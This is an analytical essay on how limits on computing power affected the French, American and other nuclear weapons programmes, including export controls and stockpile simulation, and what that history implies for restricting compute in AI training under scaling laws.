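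Carayol's idea lay almost unused for five months. Carayol was reserved, and his very short note did not explain why the design mattered. Dagens thought it would work but carried on with his own designs, and Billaud admits that he reacted coolly. In early September 1967 Jean Viard, the new head of research, called a meeting and scheduled tests of Carayol's design and two of Dagens's for the following summer. On 19 September the French military attaché in London brought brief technical information from William Cook, a former head of British thermonuclear research. A senior official saw at once that it supported Carayol's design, and within two days the management had redirected the test programme towards that design, which was tested eleven months later.

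Billaud estimates that Cook's tip saved one or two months. Viard had already put the design on the schedule, and Billaud thinks further calculations would soon have shown that Dagens's alternatives were weak. His estimate is probably near the low end of the plausible range. The laboratory had just neglected the design for five months, and Billaud suspects that without the tip, the laboratory would first have tested the principle in smaller devices. A failure in those tests could have caused a delay of much more than two months.

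Billaud also has a personal stake in the story. One of the ideas behind the successful design was his, and the article disputes the physicist Robert Dautray's claim to be the father of the French hydrogen bomb. Billaud has reasons to blame the ministers who forced him out and to play down foreign help. As the director who refused the request for more computing, he also has a reason to treat computing as secondary. Other witnesses support parts of his account. Alain Peyrefitte, the minister responsible for atomic research from January 1966, recorded de Gaulle's remarks, and both Lemaire and the physicist Jacques Bellot describe Crozier's unexpected result. The article gives only Billaud's side of the 1965 quarrel.

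### The American refusal to sell computers

France depended on American companies for large computers, and the American government used this to try to slow the French nuclear weapons programme. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) told officials to withhold technology that would help French nuclear forces by significantly affecting "timing, quality or costs". Officials could therefore refuse to supply technology solely because it would significantly speed up the French programme.

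Officials soon had to apply the rule to two computer sales. Around the end of 1964, Secretary of State Rusk wrote in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant* that the decision depended largely on whether blocking the sales would hinder the French programme enough to justify interfering with trade. He found the matter complex and made no recommendation. In the same letter, he supported selling France some uranium because refusing would cause only minor technical inconvenience and would break an agreement.

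The French Atomic Energy Commission was interested in a new generation of large machines, including Control Data's 6000 series, but the United States refused an export licence in May 1965, according to *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn 2013). Under a compromise of October 1966 between the French minister Debré and the American official Fowler, the United States lifted the embargo for the commission's civil side but kept it for the weapons division. The civil side received a CDC 6600 a year later and an IBM 360/91 in 1968.

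The refusal came a month before the quarrel over computing at Limeil, so the embargo may have made the laboratory's shortage worse. A new machine might have let Crozier or someone else notice the crucial effect earlier. However, Billaud and Journé do not mention the refusal when they explain the delay, although they list other obstacles and an American embargo would have been a convenient excuse. The first CDC 6600 also reached the civil side only after Carayol had found his design and Cook's tip had confirmed it.

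The embargo did coincide with a French effort to become independent, the Plan Calcul, a national computing programme that de Gaulle's government launched in 1966. According to *Les supercalculateurs*, the programme aimed to build a range of mid-sized business machines and had only vague plans for a large scientific computer, so it could not have replaced the missing American machines before the 1968 test. *Plan Calcul* (2022) reports that the government had meant to create an ordinary industrial business but ended up as its funder, entrepreneur and customer. France still bought many foreign computers. By 1969 it had 148 large ones, more than any country except the United States.

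The argument resumed in the 1970s, when the French weapons division wanted a CDC 7600. In 1975 two American officials, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, reported in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that France had already ordered the machine through a French affiliate of Control Data, after encouraging signals from Washington. Officials were holding up the licence because of NSAM 294 and the 1966 compromise. IBM was also protesting, because the government had consistently told it such sales were forbidden. President Giscard d'Estaing raised the sale with President Ford that August. The State Department's *France, 1973–1976* records that the Americans cited opposition in Congress and the bureaucracy but suggested a foreign policy success might make the sale possible.

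In May 1976, *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* recommended an exception. Kissinger wrote that a refusal would not stop France from developing its nuclear forces, "though it may slow that process somewhat". The French might also try to make do by combining several less advanced American computers they already owned. Ford marked no decision on the memorandum.

Kissinger wanted to approve the sale for diplomatic reasons, so he had an incentive to understate the effect of a refusal. France had also had hydrogen bombs for almost eight years when he wrote, and such a country may need computers for different purposes than one still looking for its first design. He expected the CDC 7600 to be particularly useful for designing warheads and testing them underground, and he wanted France to keep moving toward underground testing. None of these American officials estimated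 the delay in months, even though timing was one of the criteria in NSAM 294.

### Other reasons for the differences

Political priority explains the differences in the table better than computing power does. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb two years and nine months after President Truman's decision. De Gaulle, alarmed that China might get ahead, demanded a hydrogen bomb in January 1966, and France tested one two years and seven months later. Chinese officials set their target date in February 1965, two years and four months before the June 1967 test. When the time is counted from these decisions, the gap between the fastest and slowest of the three countries shrinks from almost six years to five months, even though their computers were very different.

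The choice of starting dates affects this result. Chinese leaders made the hydrogen bomb part of a central task for the nuclear industry in January 1964, and counting from then, China took almost three and a half years. All three countries could also build on years of earlier theory. But people at the time believed that urgency could change the schedule. In January 1967 a Chinese scientist speculated that France would test that year, and the Chinese designers moved their own full-scale test forward from October to before July.

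The later programmes also knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, which the Americans had spent years trying to establish. Billaud lists this among his advantages over the Americans of 1948. The Chinese theorists borrowed every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 and found only one useful sentence, which credited the bomb to a brilliant idea of Teller's. They learned from it that there was an idea to find, but not what the idea was. Such knowledge reduces the number of designs a laboratory has to explore, and so the amount of computing it needs. A shortage of computers may therefore slow the first country to try more than this comparison suggests.

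Foreign information had mixed effects. Zhang writes that China succeeded without foreign help, yet its designers began with an incomplete Soviet design, obtained by an unknown route. They studied it for about a year before concluding that it could not lead to a hydrogen bomb, so it may have delayed them. Cook's tip helped France, but only because Carayol's note already existed. Billaud thinks that without the note, the French would have struggled to understand the tip and might have suspected a trick.

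Five cases are too few to separate these influences, especially because the later programmes generally had both better computers and more knowledge. The French case still shows that good computers are not enough to develop a hydrogen bomb quickly when the government is indifferent and the designers lack the central idea, but it does not show how many months better computers would have saved.

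## What official studies found about supercomputers and weapons

In the 1980s and 1990s the United States restricted computer exports to many countries besides France. Officials had to decide how fast a computer had to be to justify restricting it, and government departments, auditors and congressional investigators all studied the question. Most of them examined which calculations a country could run on a given machine. Hardly any estimated how many months a refusal would delay a weapons programme, so their studies are better evidence of what the computers could be used for than of how long refusals delayed weapons work.

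### How the controls worked

Supercomputers became an export problem in the mid-1970s, when Cray Research began selling the first ones. Once Japanese companies could build comparable machines, an American ban was no longer enough, and in 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their controls. *Designing the Third World Bomb* (Wisconsin Academy Review, 1990) reports that they agreed not to sell supercomputers to developing countries that had rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The article comes from Gary Milhollin's Wisconsin Project, which opposed such exports. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) judges that the controls were effective until the mid- to late 1980s. The machines were large, manufacturers made few of them, and buyers needed long-term vendor support, so it was hard for a country to acquire and run one in secret.

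Progress in ordinary computers then undermined the system. In 1988 Congress defined a supercomputer as a machine that performed 160 million floating-point operations a second, and within two years the Commerce Department had to revise the figure. Officials later switched to MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which measures a machine's theoretical peak speed rather than how fast it runs a particular program. In the early 1990s they required safeguards for machines above 195 MTOPS. By 1993 makers of workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers used, found that this limit restricted their sales too. That autumn the Clinton administration raised the definition of a supercomputer to 2,000 MTOPS.

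*Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes how the administration sorted countries into four tiers in January 1996. Companies needed no licence to sell to the first tier, mainly Western Europe and Japan. They needed one to sell computers above 10,000 MTOPS to the second tier, which covered countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe. The third tier included Russia, China, India and Pakistan. Exporters needed a licence to sell a computer of 2,000 MTOPS or more to a military buyer or a suspected weapons programme there, but they could sell civilian buyers computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without one. The government practically forbade sales to the fourth tier, the countries it classed as terrorist. The speed at which a sale to a civilian buyer in China began to concern officials had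 risen 36-fold in less than three years.

A companion report with the same main title, GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) on the decision to relax the rules, found that the number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. *High Performance Computers*, a chapter from the House Select Committee's inquiry into China's acquisition of American technology, counted exports to China of machines of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS that needed no licence. There were 23 in 1996 and 123 in 1997, with another 434 due in the first three quarters of 1998.

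### Calculation in place of tests

People who favoured the sales pointed out that the first nuclear powers had built their bombs without supercomputers. Milhollin's group concedes in its article that the lack of one will not stop a country from making its first atomic bomb, but replies that in the early days tests had made up for the missing computing power. It cites an Energy Department estimate that designers needed about 180 physical tests to develop the high-explosive part of a 1955 weapon, and fewer than five by the time of the article. The number fell because designers could calculate most of what they had once learned from tests.

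These figures are for one component, not complete nuclear explosions, but the same substitution can happen in other kinds of engineering. A designer who can't predict how a part will behave has to build it, fire it, measure the result and try again. With a reliable simulation, the designer can reject most versions on the computer and build only the few that look promising. This saves materials and staff, which is crucial for poorer countries, according to the article.

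The article gives two more comparisons from the Energy Department. A Cray took twenty minutes to calculate the yield of the Manhattan Project's bomb design, which scientists in the 1940s could determine only by exploding a bomb. A team with 1940s calculators would have needed five years to do what a Cray did in a second. The second comparison is plausible. At the time, the American and Japanese governments counted any machine that did more than 100 million operations a second as a supercomputer. To do 100 million operations in five years of normal working hours, a team would have to average about three a second, which a few dozen people with desk calculators might manage.

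Faster computers probably account for only part of the fall from 180 tests to fewer than five. American laboratories had also learned from hundreds of nuclear explosions since 1955 and had improved their instruments and programs. A laboratory without that experience would have avoided fewer tests with the same machine. The Manhattan Project calculation overstates the Cray's advantage, because the people who used the Cray already knew the right answer and had decades of measurements that the wartime scientists lacked. The Energy Department was also not a neutral judge, because its own weapons laboratories were major users of supercomputers.

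Fewer tests also make a weapons programme harder to detect. According to Johnston, Senator John Glenn warned in 1989 that a country could acquire a nuclear arsenal without exploding a single device. Computing power might therefore help a government keep its programme secret even if it saved no time.

Wisconsin Academy Review uses Israel as its main example. It quotes a Pentagon-sponsored study, which found that Israeli scientists were developing programs for hydrogen bomb design but could not yet do the necessary calculations. It concludes that an American supercomputer would give them that ability. The United States and China had both designed hydrogen bombs with far slower machines, so a supercomputer was not strictly necessary. But those two countries could test their designs openly. A country that wants to avoid testing has to rely much more on calculation, so a shortage of computing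 power would be more likely to hold it back.

### What a first weapon requires

In December 1997, almost two years after the government relaxed the controls, a House committee told the Energy Department to assess the risks of selling computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to third-tier countries. According to GAO's summary of the study, which was finished in June 1998, the benefit of a faster computer depended on how complex the weapon was and, even more, on whether the country had good test data. A country starting out could probably make only simple designs, for which personal computers were adequate. Russia would gain relatively little because it had already done so many tests, although better computers could increase its confidence in its existing weapons. China would gain the most, particularly if a treaty banned all nuclear tests.

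Physicists need test data to check their programs, which they do by simulating a past explosion and comparing the result with the measurements. The more a new design differs from the tested one, the less they can trust the simulation. India and Pakistan carried out nuclear tests in May 1998, and the department thought the data might let them make better use of computers in the range of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Testing can therefore make computing more valuable as well as less necessary, because designers who have checked their programs well against a country's first tests can do without many later tests.

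The House Select Committee published estimates of the computing power that different weapons programmes would require, in MTOPS:

| Test data available | Simple weapons | Intermediate weapons | Advanced and ageing weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 200–400 | 200–400 | 400–10,000 |
| Some (one to six tests of each type) | 400–1,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 4,000–1,000,000 |
| Little or none | 400–4,000 | 4,000–10,000 | Over 1,000,000 |

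The estimates imply roughly how much extra computing power a country needs to make up for missing test data. At the upper end of each range, a country with little or no test data needs ten times as much computing power as a country with full data for a simple weapon, and more than a hundred times as much for an advanced one.

None of these figures can be a true minimum. Even 200 MTOPS is at least tens of thousands of times the speed of the ENIAC, and American designers finished their first atomic and hydrogen bombs with machines far slower than 200 MTOPS. The figures are probably closer to what a designer in the 1990s would have wanted. The committee itself described computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more as "not necessary" for designing warheads. It also observed that researchers usually want to improve their calculations when they get more computing power, which makes it hard to say how much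 they need. The Energy Department believed that personal computers could be adequate, but this is hard to reconcile with the claim that a simple weapon could require as much as 4,000 MTOPS.

### Were computers a choke point?

The 1996 rules relied heavily on a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Stanford University. In *Building on the Basics* (1995), Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart concluded that the government could no longer control the spread of American computers below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, and that this limit would rise to about 7,000 by 1997. They also found that many American military programs ran at around 7,000 MTOPS or above 10,000, so controls on the fastest machines could still protect something important. Their follow-up paper, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), set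 out three premises for such controls. Some important problems must be impossible to solve, or to solve well, without fast computers. Some hostile countries must have the skill to work on those problems, and suppliers must be able to keep the computers from those countries.

The Stanford study called a computer "uncontrollable" if tracking it would cost more than government and industry were willing to pay. It considered the computer's speed, size, ease of upgrading, number sold, sales channels and lowest price. It argued that a model on open sale would become uncontrollable after about two years, because customers then began to replace it and the maker lost track of the old machines. GAO found no empirical evidence behind these claims. The study had not calculated what tracking would cost, and its estimates of the number of units at which tracking became difficult ranged from 200 to several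 thousand. Officials could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers in the third tier at 2,000 MTOPS when the study they relied on considered such machines uncontrollable.

GAO's own evidence did not settle the matter. Its auditors found that foreign companies sold hardly any comparable machines to the third tier. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the market, one German company had made a few sales, and Japan, Germany and Britain had their own controls. But the Stanford authors were mostly worried about American machines that changed hands, and about buyers who added processors to a small computer or linked several together. GAO asked government agencies for cases in which countries of concern had illegally increased a computer's power in this way. The agencies provided none, but they might not have known about cases that did occur. Inspectors could confirm where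 a computer was but not how it was used, and China resisted all inspections until June 1998.

The Stanford study also did not determine whether the countries in question could make good use of the machines. The government had asked Goodman's team to assess this, but the team found that the government did not systematically collect the necessary information, so they discussed only American uses. The Defense Department did no threat assessment either because, according to a former official, nobody had asked it for one.

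Commerce went further than the Stanford study and questioned whether fast computers were so important. In its reply to GAO, the department wrote that many military calculations ran satisfactorily on ordinary computers whose spread nobody could control. It said that computers were not a "choke point" for military production and that access to them would not by itself improve a country's arms industry. When GAO asked for the research behind this, Commerce cited only the Stanford study. The Defense Department, by contrast, described high-performance computing in its list of critical technologies as an enabling technology for modern warfare and important for developing weapons of mass destruction. It also credited such computers with making American weapons cheaper to deploy and more effective.

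The House committee published figures on 192 American military programs. About 44% ran on computers of less than 7,000 MTOPS, and about half ran on more than 10,000, so the figures offer some support to each side. However, the committee warned that a program's importance can't be judged by the computing speed it requires. Running on a fast computer also doesn't prove that a program needed one.

Commerce and Defense were partly talking about different things. Commerce meant that a country could not turn a computer into a weapon without factories, materials, test data and engineers, which it might also lack. Defense meant that a country that already had all these could build better weapons with a faster computer. Both claims can be true. The Energy Department's 1998 findings support Commerce for countries building a first weapon and Defense for countries with an established arsenal. GAO objected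 that American law set no "choke point" standard for exports to sensitive buyers. This is a reasonable legal point, since a government may want to withhold something merely useful, but how much delay a refusal would cause depends on whether computers were a choke point.

Russia provides a small test of the disagreement. In *Testimony* (1997), the Wisconsin Project told Congress that the American company Silicon Graphics had delivered computers to the Russian weapons laboratory at Chelyabinsk in autumn 1996 without a licence. The group estimated that the machines raised the computing power available to the Russians roughly tenfold, and it predicted that Russia would now design warheads more cheaply and quickly. A year later, the Energy Department thought Russia had relatively little to gain from faster computers. If both were right about the facts, a tenfold increase in computing power brought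 only a modest benefit to a country with so much test experience. Neither reported what the laboratory did with the machines.

### India's refused supercomputers

A country that cannot buy a supercomputer may build one, and India is the usual example. India received a Cray in the 1980s, but only for forecasting monsoons. The machine ran a single program on one kind of data, so an auditor could easily have noticed any other use. India also wanted American supercomputers for the Indian Institute of Science and the Indian Institute of Technology, where many researchers would have shared them. Wisconsin Academy Review reports that some of these researchers worked on rockets and that the Reagan administration would not approve the sales.

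By 1998 India had built its own series of computers, called Param. According to GAO, American officials believed that these could reach about 2,000 MTOPS, but India would not let them test the machines. The Energy Department considered computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS useful for India's nuclear weapons programme after its tests in May 1998. If the officials' estimate was right, the American refusal to export them had not permanently kept India from having computers that fast. The department's reasoning also suggests that the Param computers would have been less useful to India before the tests, when it had much less test data.

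Param's builders used American microprocessors, so the machine did not make India independent. The export rules had restricted complete supercomputers more tightly than the parts needed to build one. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency officials similarly told GAO that the United States helped to create foreign supply by selling computers and components abroad. Param was also slow by international standards. Two Japanese companies were competing with American manufacturers to sell machines of about 20,000 MTOPS and above. The refusal may therefore have denied India only the best computers, leaving it with adequate ones.

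It is uncertain how much the refusal contributed to India's decision to build its own machines. China developed two series of supercomputers, also with American technology, while importing hundreds of finished American ones. Governments have commercial and political reasons to want a computer industry, so India might have built Param even if Washington had approved every sale. It is also unclear whether the refusal delayed Indian weapons. India's institutes presumably had less computing power in the late 1980s than the refused machines would have given them, but something other than computing power might have been holding back the weapons designers.

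### After nuclear testing stopped

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, four years before the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature. Until testing stopped, it had been what GAO called the "ultimate judge" of whether a weapon worked, and computers had helped physicists interpret the tests and plan the next ones. The laboratories then had to keep old weapons for longer than planned without exploding any to check them. *Science Based Stockpile*, a review of the Energy Department's plans by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, explains that better measurements and more computing were supposed to compensate for the missing tests. The department set up a stockpile programme in 1995, and its computing initiative was expected to cost $5 billion, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (1999).

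This work needed much more computing than designing the weapons had. Corrosion, cracks and other effects of age can make a weapon uneven, so physicists have to simulate it in three dimensions, whereas earlier designers could often use one or two. The House Select Committee estimated that complete three-dimensional models would require one million MTOPS or more, a hundred times the speed of the fastest computers American companies had exported to China. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2002) announced that it and its sister laboratory at Livermore had each completed a three-dimensional simulation of an entire exploding weapon. These were the first of their kind and the largest computer simulations ever attempted. The calculation ran for nearly 3,000 hours, or about four months, on one of the world's fastest supercomputers. A calculation of that size would not have been possible a year earlier,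 so a lack of computing power had been holding back this task.

Opinions differ on how well simulation has replaced explosive nuclear tests. In 2009 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that at its expected level of funding the simulation programme would reach its nuclear weapons milestones late and "perhaps not at all". Frank Klotz, who later ran the agency in charge of the weapons, claimed at a ceremony celebrating the programme that scientists could now simulate every aspect of a nuclear weapon and knew more about how weapons work and age than explosive tests could have taught them (Physics Today, *Program to characterize US nuclear stockpile declared a success*). However, a 2023 report by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, describes understanding of some processes central to modern weapons as incomplete. Exchange Monitor (2023)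 quotes the report's finding that the computing needed to resolve these processes fully "typically exceed[s] exascale capability" (a billion billion operations a second).

Data from old nuclear tests still matter, even with these computers. The National Academies found that the programs used to design the present stockpile still rely heavily on calibration with data from underground tests and cannot make reliable predictions outside the range of those data. The United States could give up testing partly because it had already carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests. A country that had never tested could buy the same computers but would have no way of knowing whether its simulations were right.

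An exascale machine is roughly a million times as fast as the one-million-MTOPS computer that the House committee thought might be enough for complete three-dimensional models. The National Academies still expect demand to "continue unabated", because scientists want more detailed simulations and greater confidence in the results. This unmet demand is weak evidence that a shortage of computing power delays weapons work. By 2023 the United States had maintained its arsenal for over thirty years without a nuclear test, although its physicists always wanted to run larger calculations than their computers could handle. More computing power mainly made them surer about weapons they already had, and it would allow an experienced programme to refine its designs with fewer tests. The Energy Department thought that personal computers were enough for a country making a simple first weapon, so by the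 1990s a refusal to sell supercomputers could hardly have delayed such a weapon by much.

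## How simulating a physical system differs from training a model

Weapons designers used computers to predict how an object would behave before they built it, while AI developers use them mainly to make the product itself. Applying the history of weapons computing to AI requires knowing what the computer does in each case and how less computing power affects the result.

### The cost of a grid simulation

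To simulate a storm, an explosion or the air flowing over a wing, a physicist usually divides space into small cells and time into short steps. The computer stores a few numbers for each cell, such as density, temperature and velocity. At every step it calculates from the laws of physics how each cell changes and what passes to its neighbours. *Computing & Computers* (Harlow and Metropolis, 1983) describes how Los Alamos did this during the Second World War without an electronic computer. The staff punched one card for each point in space, so a deck of cards recorded the state of the whole system at one instant. Running the deck through about a dozen business machines moved the calculation forward by one step.

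A grid with N cells along each side in d dimensions has Nᵈ cells. The number of time steps also grows with N. Information passes only between neighbouring cells, so a pressure wave must not cross more than about one cell in a single step, or small errors can grow until the numbers are meaningless. Halving the width of the cells therefore halves the longest safe time step, which doubles the number of steps. The total computation is proportional to Nᵈ × N, or Nᵈ⁺¹.

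A simulation with 100 cells a side and 100 time steps needs 10,000 cell updates in one dimension, a million in two and 100 million in three. At wartime Los Alamos, each punched card spent between one and five seconds at each machine. If the machines finished one card, representing one cell update, every five seconds, the one-dimensional problem would take 14 hours and the three-dimensional one almost 16 years. This is why the ENIAC run on the Super had only one dimension.

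Making a simulation's three-dimensional grid ten times finer multiplies the computation required by 10,000. A larger computer only partly solves the problem, because the time steps have to run one after another. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) gives an example in which the finer simulation needs a thousand times the storage and, even on a correspondingly larger machine, takes ten times as long. A job that now takes several weeks would take a year or more. Climate scientists have the same difficulty. Wehner, Oliker and Shalf (2008) estimated that a credible atmospheric model with kilometre-sized cells would need a computer sustaining at least ten million billion operations a second.

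Because of the same rule, a shortage of computing power does less harm than it might seem to. A physicist who loses nine-tenths of the available compute can still run the three-dimensional simulation by reducing the grid from 100 cells a side to 56, because the fourth root of ten is about 1.8. With the simplest methods, where the error is proportional to the width of a cell, the error rises by about 80%. With more accurate methods, the error may triple, but it starts lower.

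Symmetry reduces the work much more. If an object is the same in every direction from its centre, only the distance from the centre matters, so a single line of cells can represent it. In the example, this reduces the work by a factor of 10,000. An object that is symmetrical about an axis, like a bottle, needs a flat grid, which reduces the work by a factor of 100. According to the National Academies, early weapons calculations used one of these simplifications because computers lacked the speed and memory for anything else. This was one reason physicists had to calibrate their programs with nuclear tests.

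Weapons lose their symmetry as they age, so the physicists who look after them cannot take this shortcut. *High-Performance Computing for National Security*, the 2002 Los Alamos fact sheet that announced the first full three-dimensional simulation, cites an estimate that assessing old weapons would take 100,000 times the computing power needed to design new ones. An undated slide from the same programme, *ASCI is Developing Application Codes that Scale to Thousands of Processors*, appears to break down the same figure into a factor of 1,000 for three dimensions and finer grids and a factor of 100 for better physics. According to the slide, the programme also needed better algorithms to make its programs 10 to 100 times as fast.

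Physicists can also use small cells only where conditions change sharply, such as near a shock wave, and large ones elsewhere. If a tenth of the volume needs small cells, the simulation takes little more than a tenth of the computation that small cells throughout would require. For processes smaller than the smallest cell their computers can handle, such as turbulence, they use an approximate formula. Each of these shortcuts relies on the physicist's judgement about what can safely be left out.

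A computer's arithmetic speed is only a rough guide to how well it can run a simulation. *Requirements for ASCI* (Schwitters, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2003), a study by the JASON advisers, found that weapons simulation programs achieved between 0.5% and 15% of a machine's theoretical peak speed. The National Academies explain that these programs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. When Los Alamos tried processors with faster memory, two of its programs ran about eight times as fast without any changes to the code. The export controls of the 1990s therefore rated computers by a measure, theoretical peak speed, that often did not limit simulations. Training an AI model depends more directly on arithmetic speed, although memory can slow it too.

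### What training compute buys

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its parameters are mainly the weights that training adjusts. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and the calculation that corrects the weights takes about twice as much work again. This gives a total of about six operations:

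C ≈ 6 × P × T

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and T is the number of training tokens. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Developers measure progress during training by the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%. No model can reach zero, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted the results to a formula:

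L = E + A/Pᵅ + B/Tᵝ

E is the loss that would remain with an ideal model. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little training text. These two terms make up the reducible loss. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can lower one only by raising the other. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks and scored over seven points higher on MMLU, a broad exam-style test.

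The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 was slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours and positions of dots in a chart and repeated the fit. They noticed that margins of error as narrow as those published in 2022 would have required about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. They had also rounded the exponents too heavily.

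| | 2022 fit | 2024 correction |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for parameters, α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for tokens, β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best ratio of tokens to parameters, for a model like Chinchilla | About 70 | About 20 |
| Rise in reducible loss if compute falls tenfold | 43% | 51% |

The last row follows from the exponents. A developer with a tenth of the compute who divides it well between model size and text trains a model with roughly a third of the parameters on a third of the text, since the square root of ten is 3.2. Raising 3.2 to the power 0.35 gives 1.5, so each penalty grows by about half. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to runs on a different collection of web text and found exponents that also imply a rise of 50%.

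To halve the reducible loss, developers need about 50 times as much compute under the corrected fit and almost 90 times as much under the original fit.

These percentages describe the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained and may not hold for much larger ones. One of their three sets of experiments used budgets of up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the earlier example of a 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP training run is more than 10,000 times as large. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to the smaller runs in the 2022 data and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much compute. The predictions were poor and got worse as the gap in compute grew. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on such formulas, warns that researchers' choices about training and fitting can significantly change the conclusions. The advice on dividing a budget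 between model size and data has held up better, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports it.

### Why the loss does not date a capability

Most of the loss is irreducible, so a 50% rise in the reducible part raises the total only slightly. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's total loss was about 1.97, and a well-planned model with a tenth of the compute would have had a loss of 2.05. The typical probability the model gives the right token falls from 13.9% to 12.8%. These numbers don't show whether the smaller model would have lost the ability to help with a cyberattack.

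A model's loss is a poor measure of any particular skill because it is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 100,000 concerns a particular dangerous skill, and training reduces the loss on those tokens from 3 to 1. The model has learned a lot about the subject, but that improvement lowers its average loss by only 0.00002. A developer could also remove that material from the training data and get a model with almost the same loss and much less of the skill.

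On long tasks, small gains in reliability at each step can produce large gains in success. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a task of 50 independent steps in about 8% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Someone who measured only completed tasks would see a sudden new capability, although reliability at each step had risen gradually.

The formula also covers only the initial training on text. Developers then train models further on selected problems, connect them to tools and let them use more inference compute. Each of these steps can add capabilities without changing the loss from initial training. A tenfold cut in compute therefore makes a model worse on average, until more efficient algorithms make up for it, but developers have to test for a specific hazardous capability to find out whether the model still has it.

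### Information about a design, or the capability itself

A weapons simulation produces information, such as a prediction that one design will work and another will fail. A government can sometimes get this information by other means, as France did when William Cook's tip confirmed Carayol's design. A training run produces the weights a model needs to work. A developer who knows exactly which method to use still has to run the training or get the weights from someone who has.

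Human calculators once made up for a lack of machines, but training a model takes far too many operations for them. If all eight billion people on Earth did one operation every second without a break, the example training run would take about 140 million years. AI developers can reduce the number of operations by finding better methods, but they still need machines to do the rest.

Using compute for AI experiments resembles weapons simulation more closely than training a model does, because experiments produce knowledge that competitors can use without repeating them. Export controls can therefore slow a developer's search for methods without stopping the developer from learning what others have found.

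Weapons laboratories could also replace some calculation with physical tests. Schwitters and colleagues note that experiments are often feasible and preferable to calculation for some safety questions, such as what happens when a weapon falls or burns. Scientists working on the wartime fission bomb had to calculate because, Harlow and Metropolis write, extensive field tests were out of the question. In AI, testing can't replace training, because a test can only show what a model is already capable of. Developers can train a small model as a trial for a large one, which is cheaper but still uses compute.

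Computing was less decisive in the nuclear weapons programmes because tritium and plutonium were in short supply. Training an AI model takes electricity and data, but the only comparable material it requires is chips. In this respect, AI chips are more like plutonium than like the computers in a weapons laboratory. But a developer can use the same chips to train one model after another, while each bomb needs its own plutonium.

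Someone who wanted to use a model's advice to make a physical weapon would still need ingredients and equipment, so a shortage of those could prevent the harm even if limited compute did not. Cyber attacks and automated AI research, however, need little besides computers.

### Copies and diminishing returns

A model the size of Chinchilla takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Anyone who obtains the file has the full result of the training run and needs compute only for inference. Training such a model takes as much compute as generating about four trillion tokens with it. A weapons laboratory's programs and drawings are easy to copy too, but a country that stole them would still have to make the materials and build every weapon.

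Developers can make this difference larger by training a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. This wastes some training compute but produces a model that needs little compute to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss only for a fixed training budget, and that developers now often depart from it deliberately. A well-equipped developer can thus use extra compute once, during training, to reduce the amount every later user needs.

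More compute improves both simulations and trained models, but in a simulation the gain in accuracy often stops mattering. Finer grids bring the answer closer to what the equations imply, but once the answer is clear enough to choose a design, further precision does not produce a better bomb. More precision also doesn't help if the equations or the measurements are wrong. According to the National Academies, people often ask the weapons laboratories how much computing is enough, and the answer depends on the goal. Physicists routinely run simulations to compare different assumptions with experiments, but no existing computer could run a simulation that captured every relevant detail.

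The 2003 JASON study is a rare official attempt to work out what a computing shortage would do. The government asked JASON's scientists what would happen if the stockpile programme bought its next computers late. They modelled a cut of $33 million (24%) in 2004 funding, followed by several years of roughly flat budgets for new machines. Total computing time would have fallen below a third of demand between 2005 and 2008. They judged the risk to the programme high, but thought the few largest simulations could wait at only moderate risk. They were more concerned about the many ordinary jobs. If these came late, the programme could miss deadlines or spend $50 million to $100 million on precautions that timely simulations might have shown to be unnecessary.

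The predicted harm was lost time and money for a programme that already had working weapons. The finding also suggests that total capacity can matter more than the largest single job. The same may be true for AI developers, since OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for work other than final training runs.

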